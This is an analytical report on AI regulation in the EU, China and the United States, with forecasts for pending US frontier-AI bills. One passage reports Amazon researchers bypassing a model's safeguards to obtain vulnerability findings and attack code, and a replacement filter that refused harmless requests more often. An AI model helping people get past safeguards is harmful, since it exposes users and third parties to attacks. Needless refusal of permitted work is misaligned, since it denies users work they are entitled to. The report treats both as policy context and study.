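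The number of veto players alone would not predict this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose a law, and a majority of the European Parliament has to approve it. In the Council, ministers from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, also have to agree. But all three bodies wanted some kind of AI law, and Tsebelis's theory allows for quick change when veto players have similar preferences.

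The Commission's power to propose legislation also helped the law. Parliament and the Council cannot pass a law that the Commission has not proposed, and for most of the process the Council can amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimous vote. The Commission can therefore use its control of the agenda to start a law it wants, whereas American committee chairs can use theirs to stop a bill. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation before taking office in 2019, and the Commission published its proposal in April 2021.

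The Commission also has more to gain from rules than from spending. Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the EU relies on regulation because its budget is small and tightly controlled, while companies pay most of the cost of complying with its rules. For Commission officials, a law that companies around the world must follow is a bigger achievement than any grant program they could afford. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) notes that many observers saw the act as a bid to lead the world in AI regulation.

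Supporters justified the EU's AI Act partly as a way to protect the single market, which lets goods and services move freely among member states. If France and Germany each regulated AI differently, a company would have to meet two sets of requirements, and the EU's treaties allow it to pass common rules to prevent this. The standard solution in the EU was one common set of duties, so even companies that disliked regulation had some reason to accept it. Many American companies instead want Congress to override differing state laws without imposing comparable duties.

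Officials could also copy existing European product-safety law, which required makers of toys, elevators and medical devices to show that their products met safety requirements before selling them. Chun and colleagues recount that the Commission first designed the AI Act as this kind of law, and that Parliament then added protections for fundamental rights against the Commission's resistance. General-purpose models fit this approach badly because nobody knows all their uses in advance. Negotiators added separate rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. The strictest of these rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, reportedly a compromise between the 10^24 that Parliament favored and the 10^26 that the Commission favored.

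National interests still affected the details. French President Emmanuel Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, a French AI company. The final act exempts many open-source systems, but not models in the highest risk category.

### Delay for high-risk AI and a ban on nudification apps

The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they took effect. The Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. By then an official report had blamed digital rules for hurting European competitiveness, and the US government had criticized the EU's approach as excessive. The Commission, Parliament and Council reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the deal as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive.

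| Rule | Earlier date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps | No such rule | December 2, 2026 |

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the official reason for the delay was to have the necessary technical standards and support in place first. The act sets general goals and leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies, which were running late. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready. But the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that members of Parliament preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final text has fixed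 dates.

The ban followed public outrage over nonconsensual nude images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It covers systems that generate nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not put a system on the market to generate such material, or without reasonable measures to prevent it from doing so, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ban therefore binds developers. Michael McNamara, one of the lead negotiators, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban", according to European Parliament's *AI Act*.

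The two changes look a lot like the American record. Lawmakers retreated from a broad set of duties with high costs for many businesses, as in Colorado, and passed a narrow rule protecting identifiable victims in the same package. The timing also fits the pattern, since the original act took 32 months from proposal to political agreement and the Omnibus took less than six.

But the Omnibus is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standards were missing, and without them companies would have had to meet general legal goals with little guidance about what would satisfy a regulator. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence that cost was the true reason. Unlike Colorado, the EU did not replace the duties with milder ones. The duties are already law, so another delay would require all three institutions to act again before December 2027.

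Much of the act is also in force, and the Commission and national authorities started enforcing it on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chatbots must now disclose that they are not human, and deepfakes need labels. The Omnibus left in place the main duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Most of those models come from American companies, whereas the high-risk duties would have applied to employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe. As in Korea, the rules that kept their original schedule apply largely to foreign firms.

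### Chinese regulators issue most of the binding rules

Binding rules can take effect quickly when a regulator doesn't need a new statute for each one, as in China. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued binding rules with other agencies on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI content. By the dates Park lists, each took effect between five weeks and six months after publication. Europe's duties for high-risk AI will have taken more than three years if the new dates hold.

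Some Chinese rules are stricter than anything in American law. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a public chatbot that could influence opinion. These requirements are meant to protect the government as well as the public. Chun and colleagues note that China wants AI to follow "core socialist values".

Even China's regulators adjust rules to suit industry. The April 2023 draft of the country's generative AI rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate. The final version, issued three months later, instead called for effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted research not offered to the public. Chun and colleagues describe the process as a long exchange among officials, academics and companies rather than orders from the top.

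China's national legislature has done much less. The article on AI that it added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 mostly promised state support for research and computing, along with better ethical rules and risk monitoring. A group of scholars drafted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. The Chinese legislature thus looks more like Congress than the Chinese regulators do.

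### Which explanations travel

The Senate's special procedures cannot fully explain the pattern, since Britain and Japan produced similar results without them. They may still be what stops a mandate in Washington. Cruz's objection to Warner's bill would have had no effect in the British Parliament, but a British minister who shared his view could have chosen not to draft the bill.

A more general version of the agenda-control explanation fits the foreign cases better. In all five, the executive or a regulator largely decided what to propose. The Commission and the Korean ministry both stood to gain authority from an AI law, and both proposed duties. British and Japanese leaders gave more weight to investment and held back from proposing them. This pattern was identified after the fact in these four cases, so it needs testing in others.

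The comparison also supports the argument about interests. France defended Mistral and Korea protected its platforms, while Korea and the EU kept the duties that fell mainly on American developers. Fear of losing a technological race also extends beyond the American rivalry with China. Korea wants to be among the world's top three AI powers, and European leaders softened their law after growing worried that Europe was falling behind.

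Uncertainty explains less of the pattern. The EU passed its law without waiting for full knowledge or technical standards, although the lack of standards led to a delay. Party division matters little in South Korea, where legislators from both sides voted for the duties.

This comparison covers only six cases, counting the United States, and choosing others would change the result. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session, while Vietnam enacted a broad AI law that December. The six cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than six independent decisions would. Korea modeled its law on the EU's, borrowed the term "high-impact" from the Canadian bill and took part of its frontier rule from California's SB 1047. The EU began to loosen its act after criticism from Washington.

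## What changes when the executive restricts AI models without a statute?

Chinese regulators can bind AI companies without a new statute. The US Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026, when it used export controls, which limit what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The rest of the Trump administration's frontier AI policy that year was formally voluntary. Executive restrictions like this could make Congress more or less likely to pass a safety mandate, depending on how strict they are and how long senators expect them to last.

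### A voluntary offer of early access

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By May 2026, the White House was seeking early access to new models. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

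The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign an order on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that a few last-minute calls stopped the order, even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

Trump signed an order on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. They must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". They must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers do three things:

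- ask whether a model is covered
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order binds only agencies and mostly creates capacity. By its own terms, the relevant section of the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

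The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but thought it built significant institutions. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that agencies will share test results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding to developers. A developer has little chance of challenging a classified decision about its model.

### Export controls on two models

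Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government directed the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

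The directive did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A company that could verify its customers' citizenship might have kept serving Americans, which suggests that export law is poorly suited to regulating model safety. It can control who gets a model, but it has no standard for deciding whether the model is safe to release.

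Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the problem, and the government has not published its own.

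Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. No regulation contains these duties, but Anthropic could lose its main product again if it ignored them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

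### How voluntary were OpenAI's limits?

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names the company had shared with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

Sam Altman described a less voluntary arrangement in a memo quoted by The Decoder, in which officials would decide separately for each customer whether it could use the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports a limit of about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such severe terms. It broke no law by agreeing and could presumably have refused, but two weeks earlier Commerce had taken a competitor's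 best model off the market in an evening.

### An unpublished framework and a public accord

The administration finished the access framework in early August and kept it private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework.

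Some reported details suggest that the framework is demanding for developers. Fortune (2026) reported that models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, and that the company's own employees would have limited access. This could slow a developer that uses its unreleased models for its own work. Companies that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could take part, and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

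A Semafor column defended secrecy on the grounds that a government would want to keep information about offensive cyber capabilities and defenses private anyway. That is a good reason to hide the test questions but a weaker one for hiding the procedure, since knowing who must apply and how long a decision takes would not help an attacker.

On September 29, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and joined technology executives in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The commitment made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take. According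 to Roll Call, the signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Trump then formed a task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. On December 3 it agreed on dates with the six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

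- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline, and the pledges remain voluntary. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch on the day of the accord, but Amazon is not one of the six.

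| Measure | Legally binding? | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | On agencies only | The classified test and its threshold |
| Export controls, June 12 to June 30 | On Anthropic | The government's full reasons |
| Anthropic's promises to Commerce | No, but Commerce can reimpose controls | Which changes satisfied officials |
| Initial limits on GPT-5.6 | No, OpenAI agreed to a request | How officials judged customers |
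| Access framework, August | No | The text |
| Joint Commitment and SI Force dates | No | Little, since the White House released both |

Only one measure in the table legally bound a developer, and it lasted 18 days. Its legal force came from export controls rather than the new AI order. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly relied on an older chemicals law to make companies report on nanomaterials.

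### Less pressure on Congress, or more?

Executive action may give legislators a reason to do nothing. Speaker Mike Johnson used it this way on September 29, when he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "internal and external review" instead of describing a bill, Roll Call reported. But Johnson had already argued that AI companies could regulate themselves, so the accord probably gave him a better argument for that position.

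Executive restriction may also make a statute more attractive. A company that has lost a model overnight may prefer a strict but predictable law, and a legislator who dislikes regulation may prefer a moderate law to a severe restriction that officials can impose at will.

We can compare these predictions on the scale used earlier for agenda control, where the committee chair is at 20, the median senator at 55 and the 60-vote pivots at 35 and 75. Senators compare a bill with the policy in force, whoever made it, so executive action can change the status quo without a vote. Senators who like the bill and the current policy equally vote yes.

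| Status quo | Bills that can win 60 votes | Would the chair gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 10, no executive action | From 10 to 60 | Only from a bill below 30 |
| 20, mild action | From 20 to 50 | No |
| 60, fairly strict action | None | No bill can pass |
| 90, severe action | From 60 to 90 | Yes |

At 60, the status quo is inside the gridlock interval, so Congress cannot move it either way. At 90, Congress can act:

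1. The senator at 75 is 15 points from the status quo and 15 points from a bill at 60, and so votes for the bill. Everyone more lenient prefers the bill, which gives it at least 60 votes.
2. The chair is 70 points from the status quo but only 40 from the bill, and now wants a vote on it.
3. The median senator would like to amend the bill to 55. But that is 20 points from the senator at 75, who would then vote against ending debate. If the median senator foresees this, the bill stays at 60.
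4. If someone amends it anyway and it fails, policy stays at 90. The chair has lost nothing by allowing a vote, and no longer has a reason to fear amendments.

The same chair who blocked a bill at 55 when the status quo was 10 therefore schedules a bill at 60 when the status quo is 90. The chair supports the second bill because it loosens the rules, not because the chair has come to like regulation.

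The Joint Commitment may most closely resemble the case of mild action. If it moves the companies' conduct from 10 to 20, the chair has the policy they want and will block every change. On this scale, companies are better protected against a mandate if they mostly keep their voluntary promises than if they ignore them.

### Restrictions that may not last

In the table, executive action is permanent, but the restrictions of 2026 were imposed and lifted within weeks. Suppose the status quo is 90, and senators see an even chance that officials will soon abandon the restrictions and return policy to 10. Suppose also that senators judge a gamble by the average distance between its possible outcomes and what they want.

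If Congress does nothing, every senator between 10 and 90 then expects policy to end up an average of 40 points from their own position. A bill at 55 would be closer for anyone above 15, so it would pass easily. Strict senators accept it because they might otherwise lose the restrictions, and lenient ones because they might otherwise be stuck with them. Even the chair, who is 35 points from the bill, gains slightly. But if the chance of reversal rises above 7 in 12 (about 58%), the chair does better by waiting.

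Uncertainty has a similar effect if the executive moves policy only to 60. If policy has an even chance of returning to 10, a bill at 55 could now win 60 votes. But the chair expects policy to be an average of 25 points from their preferred position without the bill and 35 points with it, so they don't schedule it. Reversible action makes it easier to find votes for a statute but gives an unwilling chair a reason to delay. In June 2026, a chair waiting for Commerce to back down would have waited less than three weeks.

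The scale is also too simple because the status quo can differ between companies. Commerce imposed an export order on Anthropic but not on its competitors. The status quo was briefly near 90 for Anthropic, but still near 10 for a small company with a weak model. Companies in such different positions are unlikely to lobby for the same law, and some may benefit from restrictions on a rival.

### Who has asked for a statute?

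Anthropic has made the clearest industry request for a statute. When it objected to the June directive, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. The draft bill it circulated in October would regulate developers but give the government a blocking power much harder to use than the one Commerce used in June. This fits the case of severe action.

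OpenAI disliked the process too, and did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default". It was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", which an executive framework could provide without Congress. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation. Biden's policy had also relied on an executive order, so they seem to have objected more to unpredictable rules than to the lack of a statute.

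Analysts with quite different politics criticized the June actions in similar terms:

- Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that an officially voluntary program had become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".
- Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because officials acted arbitrarily and after release. The article suspected that a long feud between Anthropic and the administration, partly over military uses of Claude, had more to do with it than fear of the model.
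- Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* saw the June order as a continuation of Trump's preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking.

People were calling for a statute before the June actions. Tom's Hardware reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, jointly asked Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic. The SI Force later obtained a promise to hire auditors, but Congress could decide what auditors must examine and what happens if a company refuses.

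Most legislators who wanted a statute complained that executive policy was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the June order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider. On the day of the accord, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies preparing for enormous stock offerings would regulate themselves. Senator Josh Hawley cited national security in calling for mandatory testing before release. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted to wait for the industry to work out which self-imposed rules it could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification.

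These legislators would vote for a bill that tightens the rules, while companies that fear another June directive want one that limits the government. Both groups could support a bill that combined testing duties with clear limits on when officials may stop a release. Cruz suggested something similar when he objected to Warner's bill and said he wanted a role for independent judges. But a new AI law would not stop Commerce from using export controls again unless it explicitly restricted that power. Trump would then have to sign a bill that reduced his own discretion, or Congress would have to override his veto.

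The Joint Commitment leaves room for an easier statute that turns the companies' promises into legal duties, as California's SB 53 did with safety frameworks. If all six companies have auditors and board reviews by February 2027, a law requiring both would require little more of them and would also bind competitors that never signed. Its effect would depend on whether it specified what the auditors must check, which the December deadlines do not.

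## Which parts of the pending frontier AI bills are likely to become law?

Congress already had bills that would turn many of the companies' promises into legal duties. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Besides Warner's bill, five proposals on frontier AI stood out in early December 2026. All will die at noon on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless they pass first.

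Forecasting provisions is more useful than forecasting bills, because sponsors can reintroduce a bill and a later bill can copy parts of several earlier ones. A sensible end date for these forecasts is January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends, 17 days before Trump's term does.

### Five proposals for frontier AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment in June. On July 23 they introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four cosponsors, two from each party.

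Under the July version, a developer's duties grow with its size. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers before it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
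| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Keep a licensed outside evaluator, with access to unredacted records at any time |

This version is stricter than California's SB 53 in two ways. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company decide how demanding its framework is. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so a framework that was 30 days late could cost $30 million. But the law would grow weaker over time, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the official raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn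 to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Trahan's is the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards.

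The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the biggest problem, because most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. Maloy said she supported the act because companies would get clear rules, outsiders would check their work, and Utah could keep its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

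Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to licensing. Independent organizations would test the models. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them.

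An older bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would create a testing program in the Energy Department and require developers above a computing threshold to take part before selling a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A framework that Blumenthal's office published in 2023 went further and proposed licensing by an independent body.

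The narrowest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Homeland Security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

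### A ranking of the provisions

As a rough starting point, 2.5% of federal bills with AI titles became law over six Congresses. If ten bills contained the same provision and each had an independent 2.5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 22% of the time (1 − 0.975^10). In practice, the figure is lowered because whatever stops one testing mandate usually stops the others too. It is raised because provisions can be added to a defense or spending law, which mainly helps those that few people oppose.

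Each estimate in the table is that starting point adjusted for the provision's opponents and for the pressure on Congress in late 2026. The estimates are judgments, and a reasonable person could put most of them 15 points higher or lower.

| Provision | Who is bound | Who pays | Likely opponents | Chance of enactment by January 3, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing or new money for CAISI | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | A few budget cutters | 85% |
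| Voluntary testing program | Federal agencies | Taxpayers and developers that join | Very few | 75% |
| Incident reporting | Frontier developers | Developers, a little | Trump, some Republicans | 45% |
| Outside audits | Large developers | Developers | Trump, some developers | 35% |
| Preemption of state frontier laws | States | People those laws would protect | Safety groups, state officials, many Democrats | 30% |
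| Power to halt a model | Developers | The company whose model stops | Developers, unless courts can review the order quickly | 25% |
| Mandatory testing before release | Frontier developers | Developers or taxpayers | Most developers, Republican leaders | 20% |
| New liability for AI harms | Developers | Developers and their insurers | Business groups, most Republicans | 7% |
| Limits on automated AI research | Frontier developers | Developers | Developers, members worried about China | 5% |
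| Licensing | Frontier developers | Developers | Nearly all of the above | 5% |

The provisions that fund CAISI and establish it in law are the most likely to pass because they require nothing of companies. The executive branch created the center, so a later administration could close it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft included a long-standing bipartisan bill to give the center a basis in statute, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* puts the draft's funding at $300 million for three years of model evaluations.

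People who oppose mandates can support CAISI as a substitute for them, while people who want strict mandates can support it as a precondition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The more likely failure is that Congress establishes CAISI but underfunds it.

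A voluntary testing program would be almost as easy to pass, since it would mostly put into law what companies and agencies already do. It is slightly less likely to pass because Congress may see no need for a statute when the executive branch already has a program.

Incident reporting is the safety mandate most likely to become law. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers already have to report incidents in California and will have to in New York from January 2027, so a federal duty would add little work. The binding state laws that survived also cost large developers little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that make developers publish and follow safety frameworks, which suggests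 that a federal version of those rules would probably pass in the same law as incident reporting.

Outside audits cost more, and their independence is harder to ensure. The July FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other but let the developer pay for the audit, much as companies pay their accountants. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors would have little reason to oppose a mild version, but one that specified what auditors must examine would meet more resistance.

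The power to halt a model is less of an outlier than it sounds, because companies could gain from a carefully written one. In the July FRONTIER Act it works as follows:

1. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer usually gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
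3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
4. A developer that disobeys can owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

The same section would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce had to use it instead of export controls, but Commerce might have answered that it was acting on other national security grounds. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials act first and defend the order afterward. A compromise between these positions is plausible, but Trump seems less likely to agree to one, since it would limit his officials.

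The duty to keep a working off switch has perhaps a 35% chance of becoming law, which is higher than the chance for the government's power to use the switch. Any responsible developer should already have one, and Senator Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a version that the companies themselves would control.

Mandatory testing ranks lower because the burden on developers depends on how long the tests take. A week's delay would be a nuisance, but a developer could lose its lead during a three-month delay. Hawley described his bill as a modest step, telling Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Senators who oppose regulation may still object because the process is compulsory.

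Trial lawyers would support new liability rules, but their support also makes the rules partisan. The Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless considers liability for severe harms the backstop that would create consequences for violating other obligations.

Automated AI research is the clearest example of a concern that Congress can address with either type of law. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI only to track how well AI systems do such research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Because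 the monitoring bill binds an agency, the theories predict that it is much more likely to pass than the limits. The monitoring bill has perhaps an even chance of becoming law, and the limits roughly 5%.

The argument about rivalry with China is also strongest against such limits, because they are meant to slow American research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on X that he would accept a universal pause only if it was verifiable and included China, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

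### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is next in line. In October she published a governance framework with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). In the House, Mike Johnson will no longer set the schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of his party's efforts on AI.

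A new chair can schedule a markup, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and far more to override a veto. In September, Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over AI companies.

The 0 to 100 strictness scale used for agenda control illustrates the effect of each obstacle. The status quo is 10, and the old chair's position was 20.

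1. Suppose the new chair wants 65 and the president will veto any tightening. A bill then needs 67 senators, and the most lenient of the strictest 67 wants 28.
2. That senator will accept a bill up to 46, since 46 and 10 are both 18 points away.
3. The old chair would have blocked a bill at 46, which was 26 points away when the status quo was only 10. The new chair schedules it gladly.
4. If the companies' voluntary promises have already moved their conduct to 20, the senator at 28 will accept nothing above 36.

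The election therefore affects whether a vote takes place, and the veto limits how strict the resulting law can be. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the House could also override a veto. But Congress rarely overrides one, so a bill Trump is willing to sign has much better odds of becoming law than one he won't sign.

A stricter chair may also refuse a weak bill, since a mild law can make a strict one harder to pass later. Democrats who expect to win the presidency in 2028 could decide to wait. Trahan argued against waiting in an early December op-ed in Transformer, which suggests that some of her colleagues were tempted to. This is one reason incident reporting stays below 50% in the table even though many people in both parties support it.

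Several committees could claim a say over AI, whichever party controls them. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It is well placed in the first, where Obernolte and Trahan have seats, as do two of their four partners on the June draft, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. But a bill that gives power to the Homeland Security or Energy Department would involve other committee chairs, and new liability rules would interest the judiciary committees.

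Two Democrats have suggested ways around this. Solender reported that Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to his party's leaders. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint House and Senate committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The atomic energy committee is an awkward model for safety because it resisted an independent nuclear regulator. Existing chairs would also have to give up some authority, which they seldom do willingly.

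Whitesides, Beyer and Moran are also starting a House caucus on AI safety and innovation. A caucus can organize members and draft amendments, but it can't send a bill to the floor.

### Would Congress trade federal duties for preemption?

Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws, and many Democrats want federal duties on developers. A safety mandate probably has the best chance of avoiding his veto if the same law also overrides state laws. The July FRONTIER Act was close to that bargain, and its history shows how hard it is to agree on the terms.

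The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argued that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

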